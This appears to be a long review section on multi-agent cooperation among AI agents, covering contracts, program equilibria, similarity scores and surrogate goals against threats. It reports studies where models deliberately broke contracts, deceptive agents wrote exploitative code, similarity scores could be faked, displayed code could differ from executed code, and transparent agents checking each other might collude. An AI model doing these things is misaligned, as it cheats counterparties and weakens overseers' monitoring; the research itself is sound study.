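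A contract can stop defection without dividing the gains fairly. On boards where one player could reach the goal without help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A selfish agent in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to sign. When Wyse and colleagues let players trade shares of their final points instead, the terms became much more lopsided. In 39% of these contracts, only one player received anything from the other.

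The experiment used six fairly small or old models, and most results come from one run per board. The ranking of contract types could well change with stronger models.

### When breaking the contract pays

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that nobody enforces, using the newer models Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its main setting, a caterer and a customer negotiate an eleven-week contract in ordinary language. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even weeks. Ingredients can change in price, spoil or go missing.

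To measure compliance separately from negotiating skill, Sajja and colleagues gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program called the rational conditional complier. The program does the best it can for itself within the contract's terms, but stops fulfilling its own obligations if it detects that the other side has broken the contract. It is essentially a reciprocal agent that uses the contract to define defection, so unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, it doesn't have to estimate how much every move gained its partner.

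The models broke the contract against this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, and earned about 6% more than the complier would have in its place. According to a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, most of the customers' violations were deliberate, but only about half of the suppliers' were. Making the contracts easier to fulfill didn't help.

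The final payment is a realistic example of the last-round problem from the first section. Moving it before the last delivery would only shift the temptation to defect to the caterer.

The models violated the contract partly because the prompts told them to maximize utility and gave them no reason to honor it. Telling them not to break it first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut violations to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Customers' earnings then fell to about the conditional complier's level, and suppliers' earnings fell well below it.

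The models were much better at protecting themselves. When the other side never performed, they stopped performing too in at least 89.5% of games, although Claude Opus 5 lost more than the others as a supplier before it stopped. These models are usually hard to exploit, but they exploit reliable partners when the contract allows it.

### Terms that don't cover everything

Real contracts are incomplete. They may leave some choices open or require something that turns out to be impossible. If the caterer's tomatoes spoil, a contract that lists only quantities doesn't specify what either side should do next. Extra clauses can help, for example by letting the caterer send another dish of equal value, make up the shortfall next week, or accept a smaller payment.

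In the negotiations that Sajja and colleagues ran, the models left out such clauses unless the prompt suggested them. They agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. In one environment with very unpredictable suppliers, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better.

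Adding the clauses helped less than theory predicts. When prompts encouraged the models to include them, the contracts were hardly more complete or easier to fulfill, which suggests that writing a clause and choosing the right one are different skills.

Incomplete terms also make strict enforcement risky. In CT-Bench, a player that couldn't make a promised payment scored zero for the whole game. This rule deters empty promises, but it would punish the caterer as harshly for bad luck as for cheating.

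### Who enforces

The payment in the shared-budget contract deters defection only if somebody can tell who defected. Suppose a judge gets this wrong with probability e, in either direction, and makes anyone it considers a defector pay the other side t. Defecting then raises the expected payment by (1 − 2e)t and still gains 1 point, so cooperation is the better move if

$$t > \frac{1}{1-2e}$$

A payment of 2 therefore works as long as the judge is wrong less than a quarter of the time. A larger payment can make up for a worse judge, but an honest agent then loses more from each mistake. If the judge is no better than chance, no payment is large enough.

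*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) surveys the systems that could do this outside a simulation. With escrow, a third party holds the money until the conditions are met. This would solve the last-payment problem in the catering contract, because the customer would have paid the third party before the final delivery. An assurance contract collects pledges only if enough people join, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does. This suits public goods because nobody risks paying alone.

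A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger, that makes payments automatically when its conditions are met. It works for AI agents without modification, and the other side can read the program before agreeing. Its main limitation is that it needs a reliable digital source for the relevant facts. A smart contract could easily check how many tokens Viktor's agent used, but not whether a caterer's soup was good.

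Courts can handle vaguer terms, but an AI agent isn't a legal person and has no assets to seize. Chan and colleagues therefore propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions. This would also make it harder for a defector to start again under a new name. The identity could stay hidden from everyone except authorized parties, such as a court.

Users may be able to get around some commitment devices. If the commitment rests only on training an agent to take a certain action, the agent's user can shut it down before it acts. Money in escrow doesn't have this problem. Another option is a reversible transaction, which an independent party could undo if it found that one agent had tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

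### Harm to outsiders

Sellers could use the same devices to collude, for example through a contract that fines any seller that cuts its price. Tewolde et al. and Chan et al. both warn that better cooperation between agents can harm outsiders. Smart contracts may be worse than courts here, because they would carry out a price-fixing agreement that a court could refuse to enforce.

People who can't use such devices may also lose out. If agents with good contracting tools mostly deal with each other, anyone without such an agent could face worse terms.

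### Training models to keep agreements

Sajja and colleagues consider it unclear how to train language models to be rational and cooperative contractors. Existing training work addresses related problems. In *AgentLTL* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's compliance with formal rules for using tools from 0.51 to 0.77, and its answers also became more accurate. So models can learn to follow explicit procedures, but following rules for using tools doesn't usually require giving up profit.

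*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) trains agents to decide what joint plan to propose and whether to commit to it. The plan takes effect only if everyone commits, and the environment then enforces it. Because of this enforcement, the agents learn to use a commitment device but don't learn to keep their word without one.

Most training for negotiation doesn't reward models for cooperating without being exploitable. The 30-billion-parameter model in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learned to extract more than twice the surplus that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model less selective about deals. Its reward was zero whether it accepted a bad deal or walked away, so nothing discouraged it from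 accepting. An agent with this flaw could lose money by signing binding contracts on bad terms.

A natural way to reward an agent for keeping agreements would be to adapt the betrayal penalty of Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi. The agent would receive its own payoff, minus a penalty if it broke the contract while its partner was still complying. If the penalty exceeded what the agent could gain by withholding a final payment, it would learn to pay. The penalty would not apply once the partner had broken the contract, so the agent could still defend itself. This approach is untested, and training would need contracts with a wide range of loopholes, or the agent might learn to follow a contract's wording while exploiting its loopholes.

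### Do devices replace trained dispositions?

Where a contract covers every relevant action and enforcement is reliable, a selfish agent that understands the contract is enough. In other cases, even weak enforcement makes reciprocity easier to learn. Suppose the defector has to pay its cooperating partner t, with t less than 1. In the repeated game, cooperating now costs 1 − t, and the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 − t. A naive learner then comes to cooperate if the partner's reciprocity r satisfies

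$$r > \frac{1-t}{\gamma\,(3-t)}$$

With γ = 0.9 and a payment of half a point, the threshold falls from 0.37 to 0.22. So a payment too small to produce cooperation in a single round can still help two agents that interact regularly.

It doesn't help in the last round, when an agent still gains half a point by defecting. Preventing this defection requires either stronger enforcement or an agent that puts some value on keeping its agreement.

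## Agents that can inspect each other

A conditional promise can be credible without an enforcer if the other side can see in advance how the agent will decide. Suppose Viktor's agent hands tonight's decision to a short program that Nadia's agent can read. Viktor's agent can't promise one thing and do another, because the program that makes the promise also makes the move. Unlike tit-for-tat, this works even in a single round between strangers.

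### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then makes its player's move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's simplest example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Nadia and Viktor both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3 points. If Viktor submits anything else, Nadia's program defects, so Viktor gets at most 1. CliqueBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only with an exact copy, which also cooperates.

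Against the same partners, CliqueBot gets the same payoff as an agent that delegates to the mediator in the previous section, but it needs no third party. It also has the mediator's weakness that mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The bigger problem is that CliqueBot is brittle. One extra space or renamed variable makes two such programs defect on each other, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Two firms would have to agree on every character of the text, and neither could improve its copy alone.

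### Proof instead of matching

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a program should cooperate when it can prove that the other program will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version with a limited search. DUPOC searches all texts of up to k characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

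DUPOC is never exploited, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Whether two copies cooperate is less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles it. If a proof system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then it can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

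1. Take the statement "both copies cooperate".
2. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. Anyone can prove step 2 by reading the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both copies find a proof and cooperate, provided k is large enough.

This reasoning depends only on what the programs do, so it also covers two versions of DUPOC with different source code.

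Such programs can behave counterintuitively. Two copies of CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC gives CUPOD, and the same swap turns the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate into a proof that two CUPODs defect. Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs must make opposite moves, and since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD therefore gets 0 points against DUPOC and only 1 against its own copy.

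Proofs are also expensive to find, and no method can work out what every possible program will do.

### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also run the other program and copy its move. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is to cooperate immediately with a small probability ε and simulate otherwise. With ε = 0.1, two such programs run an average of nine nested simulations before one cooperates immediately, and every program up the chain copies that move.

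Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this resembles a repeated game. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, plays the role of the continuation probability δ. With the running example's payoffs, cooperating with such a program gives up 1 point and gains 3(1 − ε), so it is worthwhile when 1 − ε exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for δ in the first section.

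The program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with a defector 10% of the time. In larger groups, a program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so their number grows without end if ε is below 1/2.

The next table compares one-round scores under the running payoffs, assuming that k is large and ε is 0.1:

| Program | Exact copy | Same program, reworded | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector |
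|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

DUPOC comes out best in this small field. It also leaves unconditional cooperators unharmed, whereas CliqueBot exploits them.

### Language models that write and read the programs

For years, reading an unfamiliar opponent's code was too hard to be useful. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models make code much easier to interpret.

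Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models were less accurate on programs that use randomness. The correct answer is yes for both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell which partners are exploitable.

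Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write Python programs to play each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and each program received its opponent's code as input. Between matches, each model could study the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The prompts created three types of agent: selfish ones that only maximized their score, cooperative ones that also had to avoid deception and exploitation, and deceptive ones that could mislead opponents, including through how their code looked.

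GPT-4o classified the resulting programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints much. The selfish agents mixed attack and defense. From the second match on, only 9.9% of programs showed no sign of being written in response to the opponent's previous program.

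The selfish and deceptive agents took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one made up entirely of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, selfish agents displaced the other two types.

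However, it is hard to attribute the cooperation to the programs' ability to read each other's code. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play. A single-round version would be a better test, because an agent could then reciprocate only by reading the opponent's code.

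### Searching for better programs

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a search procedure to write such programs. One agent's code stays fixed while o4-mini writes a program in response. The system runs the two programs together, reports any errors and the score to the model, and uses this feedback to adjust the model's prompt without changing its weights. After several attempts, the agents switch roles.

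In three small coordination games, the method found the best joint outcome almost immediately, including one where a mismatch could bring a 30-point penalty. In a grid world where two agents must collect food together, results were unstable and got worse in the later steps.

Both agents wanted the same outcome in all of these games, so the results don't show whether either could be exploited. Lin, Zhu and colleagues justify sharing the code partly on the grounds that the agents have no reason to deceive each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same search could easily lead to mutual defection, because each program is a reply to one fixed opponent, and the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect. Being able to inspect an opponent makes conditional cooperation possible, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents that could see each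 other's policies still failed to learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning.

### Strategies in plain language

If a language model will interpret the code anyway, the players could write their strategies in ordinary language. Glass tested this with a game in which one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units with a recipient or keeps everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and carried out the dictator's strategy. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles.

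Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing costs the dictator 0.68 points of utility and gives the recipient 3.43. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except overly generous ones | 59.0 |
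| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Both unconditional strategies were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Four of the nine strategies, including Selfish, took from Generous.

The second and third strategies in the table are both conditional cooperators, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional sharers for rewarding defectors, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes advantage of unconditional sharers. Two agents can therefore agree completely about reciprocity and still take from each other because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

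Strategies written in prose are much less brittle than those that rely on exact matching. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings, they agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 cases, respectively. When two Mirrors meet, their rule, "share if they would share with me", is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. The strategies don't determine which happens, so the judge's choice of sharing reflects its own tendencies. In practice, the judge also enforces the strategies, since it carries out each one as written and nobody can publish one strategy and follow another.

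### When agents see only part of the picture

Agents will rarely have complete access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial visibility by giving each of eight simple programs only a set of probabilities about which program it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of partners it would cooperate with was high enough.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as visibility increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected the partner's behavior, mutual defection was still the only equilibrium outcome after 47% of the uncertainty was removed. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% was enough. The exact figures depend on these eight programs, but the tradeoff is more general. A program that accepts weaker evidence can cooperate more often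 but can also be wrong about its partner. DUPOC loses its guarantee against exploitation under these conditions.

Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation partly as a danger. If developers use AI agents to check other agents' work, agents that can see each other's inner workings may find it easier to collude.

### Telling an agent how similar its partner is

A simpler form of partial visibility is to give an agent a single number for how similar its partner's decisions are to its own. Suppose two agents are defecting, and one thinks that if it switches to cooperating, its partner will do the same with probability s. Switching then earns 3s on average instead of 1, so it seems worthwhile when s exceeds 1/3. If both are cooperating, switching to defection earns 4 − 3s on average instead of 3, which is worse when s exceeds 1/3.

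This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that put the threshold at 50%. Each model was given a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

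In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to self-interest rather than the welfare of both players. When the benefits of cooperation increased, most of the models that responded to the score began to cooperate at lower scores, as the formula predicts. In a public goods game with more than two players, similarity scores were much less effective.

Cooperation doesn't seem to depend on agents being the same model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a matching copy of themselves. Agents may not need an explicit similarity score either. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents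 that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, and attributed this to the agents inferring that their partners are similar to them.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from how pairs of models actually answered existing test questions. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests recovered about 72% of the gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Scores based on very hard exam questions recovered only 2%, because the models' answers differed too much. When the models instead rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers or reasoning, their ratings recovered 40% to 80% of the gap.

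Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% just above mediation, but they seem to compare it with averages over the four games in *CoopEval*. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts recovered 77% to 84%. This comparison is also rough, because the two studies used different models.

### Could someone fake the score?

An attacker that convinces an agent that the two of them are 95% similar and then defects would get 4 points and leave the agent with none. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on language models, but existing results suggest it would often work.

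In one experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about the partner. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to this score much as they did to others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized it as noise but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn against using similarity scores that nobody can verify.

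A genuine score can also mislead. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score, yet most scores between the tested models were high, from 62% to 99%. A model that cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score would have got nothing. Agreement on moral questions or personality tests is evidently a poor predictor of whether two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

A safer score would come from an independent tester, using dilemmas close to the one the agents face. But an attacker could train its agent to match others in the tests and defect elsewhere. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it inspects the whole program that will make the decision.

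### Weights are not readable policies

Most language model agents' decisions come from their weights, which other agents can't read as they would read code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe two obstacles. First, a network that takes another network's billions of parameters as input would have to be enormous, and the other network would then have to grow to read it. Second, very different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, because reordering a network's internal units changes the list of numbers but not what the network does.

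Checking that two agents have identical weights is much easier, but it isn't enough. Nadia's and Viktor's agents may run on the same model with different instructions. A strict CliqueBot would have to compare the instructions and surrounding software too, and would then almost always defect.

An agent can avoid the problem by writing a short program that makes its decisions, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. This works for decisions simple enough to put into code. If the program calls a language model to judge an offer, other agents can learn little from its code about what it will do.

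### The code on display may not be the code that runs

Viktor's agent could show Nadia's agent a copy of DUPOC and then run a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players don't randomize, and each can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are the equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

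Testing an agent's behavior instead of reading its code leaves a similar gap, because the agent can behave differently on any input that the tests didn't cover. The gap is larger if the agent can recognize when it is being tested.

In the experiments with programs, the researchers' own software ran exactly the code that the players had submitted. Outside a laboratory, a neutral host or a smart contract would have to do this. The players would then rely on a third party again, but its job would be easier than a judge's, because it would have to run the right program but wouldn't have to decide who broke a promise.

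Even with a trustworthy host, visible programs don't guarantee fair terms. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable split in which each player gets more than the other could limit it to, which is 1 point in the running example. Viktor could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Nadia's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. A threat is as credible as a promise when the other side can see the program and it can't be changed, so Nadia's best reply is to accept 1.8 points while Viktor gets 3.4. This is the same split the extortioner in the first section obtained over many rounds.

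## Responding to threats

A reciprocating agent protects itself by withdrawing cooperation, but this helps little when another agent threatens to harm it unless it hands something over. An extortioner in a repeated game only withholds some of its cooperation, so the victim can always fall back on mutual defection. A threatener can leave its target worse off than mutual defection would, by doing something that also hurts the threatener and that it would otherwise have no reason to do. Retaliating afterwards doesn't undo the damage, and there may be no later round to retaliate in.

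Language models differ in how readily they make threats. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate model that refused to complete a task. The results differed clearly between developers, and Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats.

### Giving in or refusing

Suppose Alice demands $200 from Bob's agent and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads, which would cost Bob's business $500. If she is serious, giving in is $300 cheaper for Bob than refusing. But whether Alice makes the threat depends on how she expects the agent to respond. If it gives in with probability p, and she runs the ads whenever it refuses, she gains 200p − 100(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/3.

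Suppose ten people are in Alice's position. Nine of them make the threat only if they would gain from it on average. The tenth makes it regardless, perhaps because she doesn't believe the agent will refuse.

| Bob's agent | Threats made | Bob's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 10 | $2,000 |
| Gives in half the time | 10 | $3,500 |
| Always refuses | 1 | $500 |

Refusing deters nine threats, but Bob suffers the full harm from the tenth. It is the cheapest policy here, but if the ads did more than $2,000 of damage, always giving in would be cheaper. Giving in half the time is the worst of the three because it attracts every threat and still leads to ads in half the cases. A language model could easily end up with this policy, since its answers vary from one sample to the next.

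### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat harmless to the agent's principal (the person it acts for) even if the threatener carries it out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears being killed makes itself care just as strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Anyone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

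Burning money is a more practical choice. Bob has his agent treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as Alice spending $100 on ads against him. The possible outcomes are then:

| Threat and outcome | Alice | Bob | What Bob's agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Ads, agent refuses | −$100 | −$500 | −$500 |
| Burning money, agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
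| Burning money, agent refuses | −$100 | $0 | −$500 |

Alice loses nothing by threatening to burn money instead. That threat also costs her $100 to carry out, and it works just as often because the agent counts the two threats as equally bad. Bob is $500 better off whenever the agent refuses and Alice follows through. If all ten threateners switched and the agent gave in half the time, Bob would lose $1,000 instead of $3,500.

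The agent has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it gave in less often when Alice threatened to burn money, she would go back to threatening ads.

The new goal also shouldn't affect the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. An agent that wanted to prevent all burning of money might waste Bob's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann suggests choosing something that rarely happens, like the sphere, or having the agent care only when the act is part of a threat. He also recommends a goal with no upper limit on the possible loss, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to burn more money. If the goal concerned only a single sphere, she might add the original threat as well.

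### Why the two sides needn't agree on what is fair

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who have representatives play a game for them. They ask whether the players can change their representatives' instructions so that the result is a Pareto improvement no matter how the representatives would have played the original game. "Safe" refers to this guarantee.

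Bob could instead pay Alice a fixed sum not to threaten him, but the right sum depends on how likely she was to threaten him and how likely his agent was to give in. They may disagree about both, and each has a reason to exaggerate. The surrogate goal avoids that argument because it leaves both sides' bargaining positions unchanged.

The same approach works in games without an explicit threat. In Chicken, neither driver will accept a coin toss over who swerves if each expects the other to swerve anyway. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version where each driver loses 9 points in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. The second driver would never choose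 this move, because swerving always earns more points.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the drivers play a mock game first, with a binding contract that turns its result into real moves and payments. If the mock result is that the first driver dares and the second swerves, the second really concedes, and the first pays back 3 of the 8 points. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The contract handles the other results similarly, so that every payoff v becomes

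$$v' = 0.5\,v + 2.5$$

Each driver loses 2 points in a mock crash instead of 9. No payoff is lower than in the real game, and each driver's options rank in the same order, so both should play the mock game as they would have played the real one. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often.

This method needs an enforced contract between the two agents, while a surrogate goal changes only one of them. The other agent still has to believe that the change was made.

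### Teaching a language model to care about burned money

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then checked them and corrected most by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spend a certain amount on spreading damaging rumors. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, with a threat such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, to identify models that give in to any threat.

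In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial, since the model refuses both the original threat and the surrogate one. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a standard prompt that told the models to give in to serious threats and ignore silly ones.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user. The second was fine-tuning, which they did only with GPT-3.5. They collected answers to the default threats and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. Some of these answers included reasoning about harms that were not in the surrogate threats, but the training worked anyway. It worked better with GPT-3.5's own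 answers than with answers from the stronger GPT-4.

The third method splits the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text with an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if step 1 found nothing.

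In the third step, the model doesn't know that the threat was originally harmless. If it did, it might reason that its user has nothing to lose and refuse. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond to both threats in the same way. The fourth method also uses these steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

To score a method, Oesterheld and colleagues compared the original model's probability of giving in to the default threat with the modified model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios:

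$$D=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(p_s^{\text{surrogate, after}}-p_s^{\text{default, before}}\big)^2\Big]$$

A perfect method scores zero, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Each probability is an estimate from 20 answers, so chance alone would create a gap. If both true probabilities were 50%, for example, the raw squared difference would average 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 points. The expected effect of chance is subtracted from each score, so an estimate can come out slightly below zero.

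Fine-tuning scored best, closely followed by the three-step method, with or without the trained translator. The simple prompt did much worse. The order of the top two is uncertain because the ordinary three-step method barely worked on GPT-3.5, the only fine-tuned model. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change how the agent responds to one kind of threat and nothing else. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody was using it as a threat, such as when a bush fire approaches a house with cash inside. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' choices:

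| Method | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a bit over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 |

The three-step method does well here because the model receives the original text, with no mention of surrogate goals, whenever the first step finds no threat to burn money.

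Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method measurably changed the responses to default threats, and neither made the models give in more often to pointless ones. Both had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. With this prompt, however, GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

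The three-step method is therefore the better choice overall, though it takes up to three model calls per decision. All the models named here are now old, and newer ones might follow the simple prompt more reliably.

The scenarios also offered only two responses, giving in or not. A real business could answer negative ads with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Nobody played the threatener, so the experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless one.

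### Would threateners switch?

If both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats to run ads. If the agent gives in to 50% of threats to burn money and 48% of threats to run ads, Alice makes an average of $50 by threatening to burn money and $44 by threatening to run ads. If she threatens to run ads anyway, the agent's greater resistance costs Bob an average of $6 per threat.

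Matching the costs of the two threats is harder. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is. Negative ads might damage Alice's own reputation or provoke a reaction from third parties. Baumann (2019) models such costs in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose these effects cost her another $150. Against an agent that gives in half the time, threatening to run the ads would then lose Alice $25 on average, so she wouldn't make that threat. Threatening to burn $100 would still earn her $50, so the surrogate goal exposes Bob to a threat he would not otherwise have faced. He could fix this by having the agent give the same weight only to a threat to burn $250, but he would need to know about the extra $150.

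Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. If she doesn't, she threatens ads as before, and the agent responds as before, so Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal. She has good reason to doubt it, because once she has threatened to burn money, Bob would save $200 by overruling his agent and refusing. If she expects him to do that, she will stick to ads. Bob therefore has to make it hard for himself to take back the decision from his agent.

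The three-step method may help with this because its equal treatment of the two threats comes largely from a short program. A neutral host could run that program and show it to Alice, which is easier than proving what a fine-tuned model's weights will do. In some cases, it might also be enough for the other side to verify a commitment afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on such commitments.

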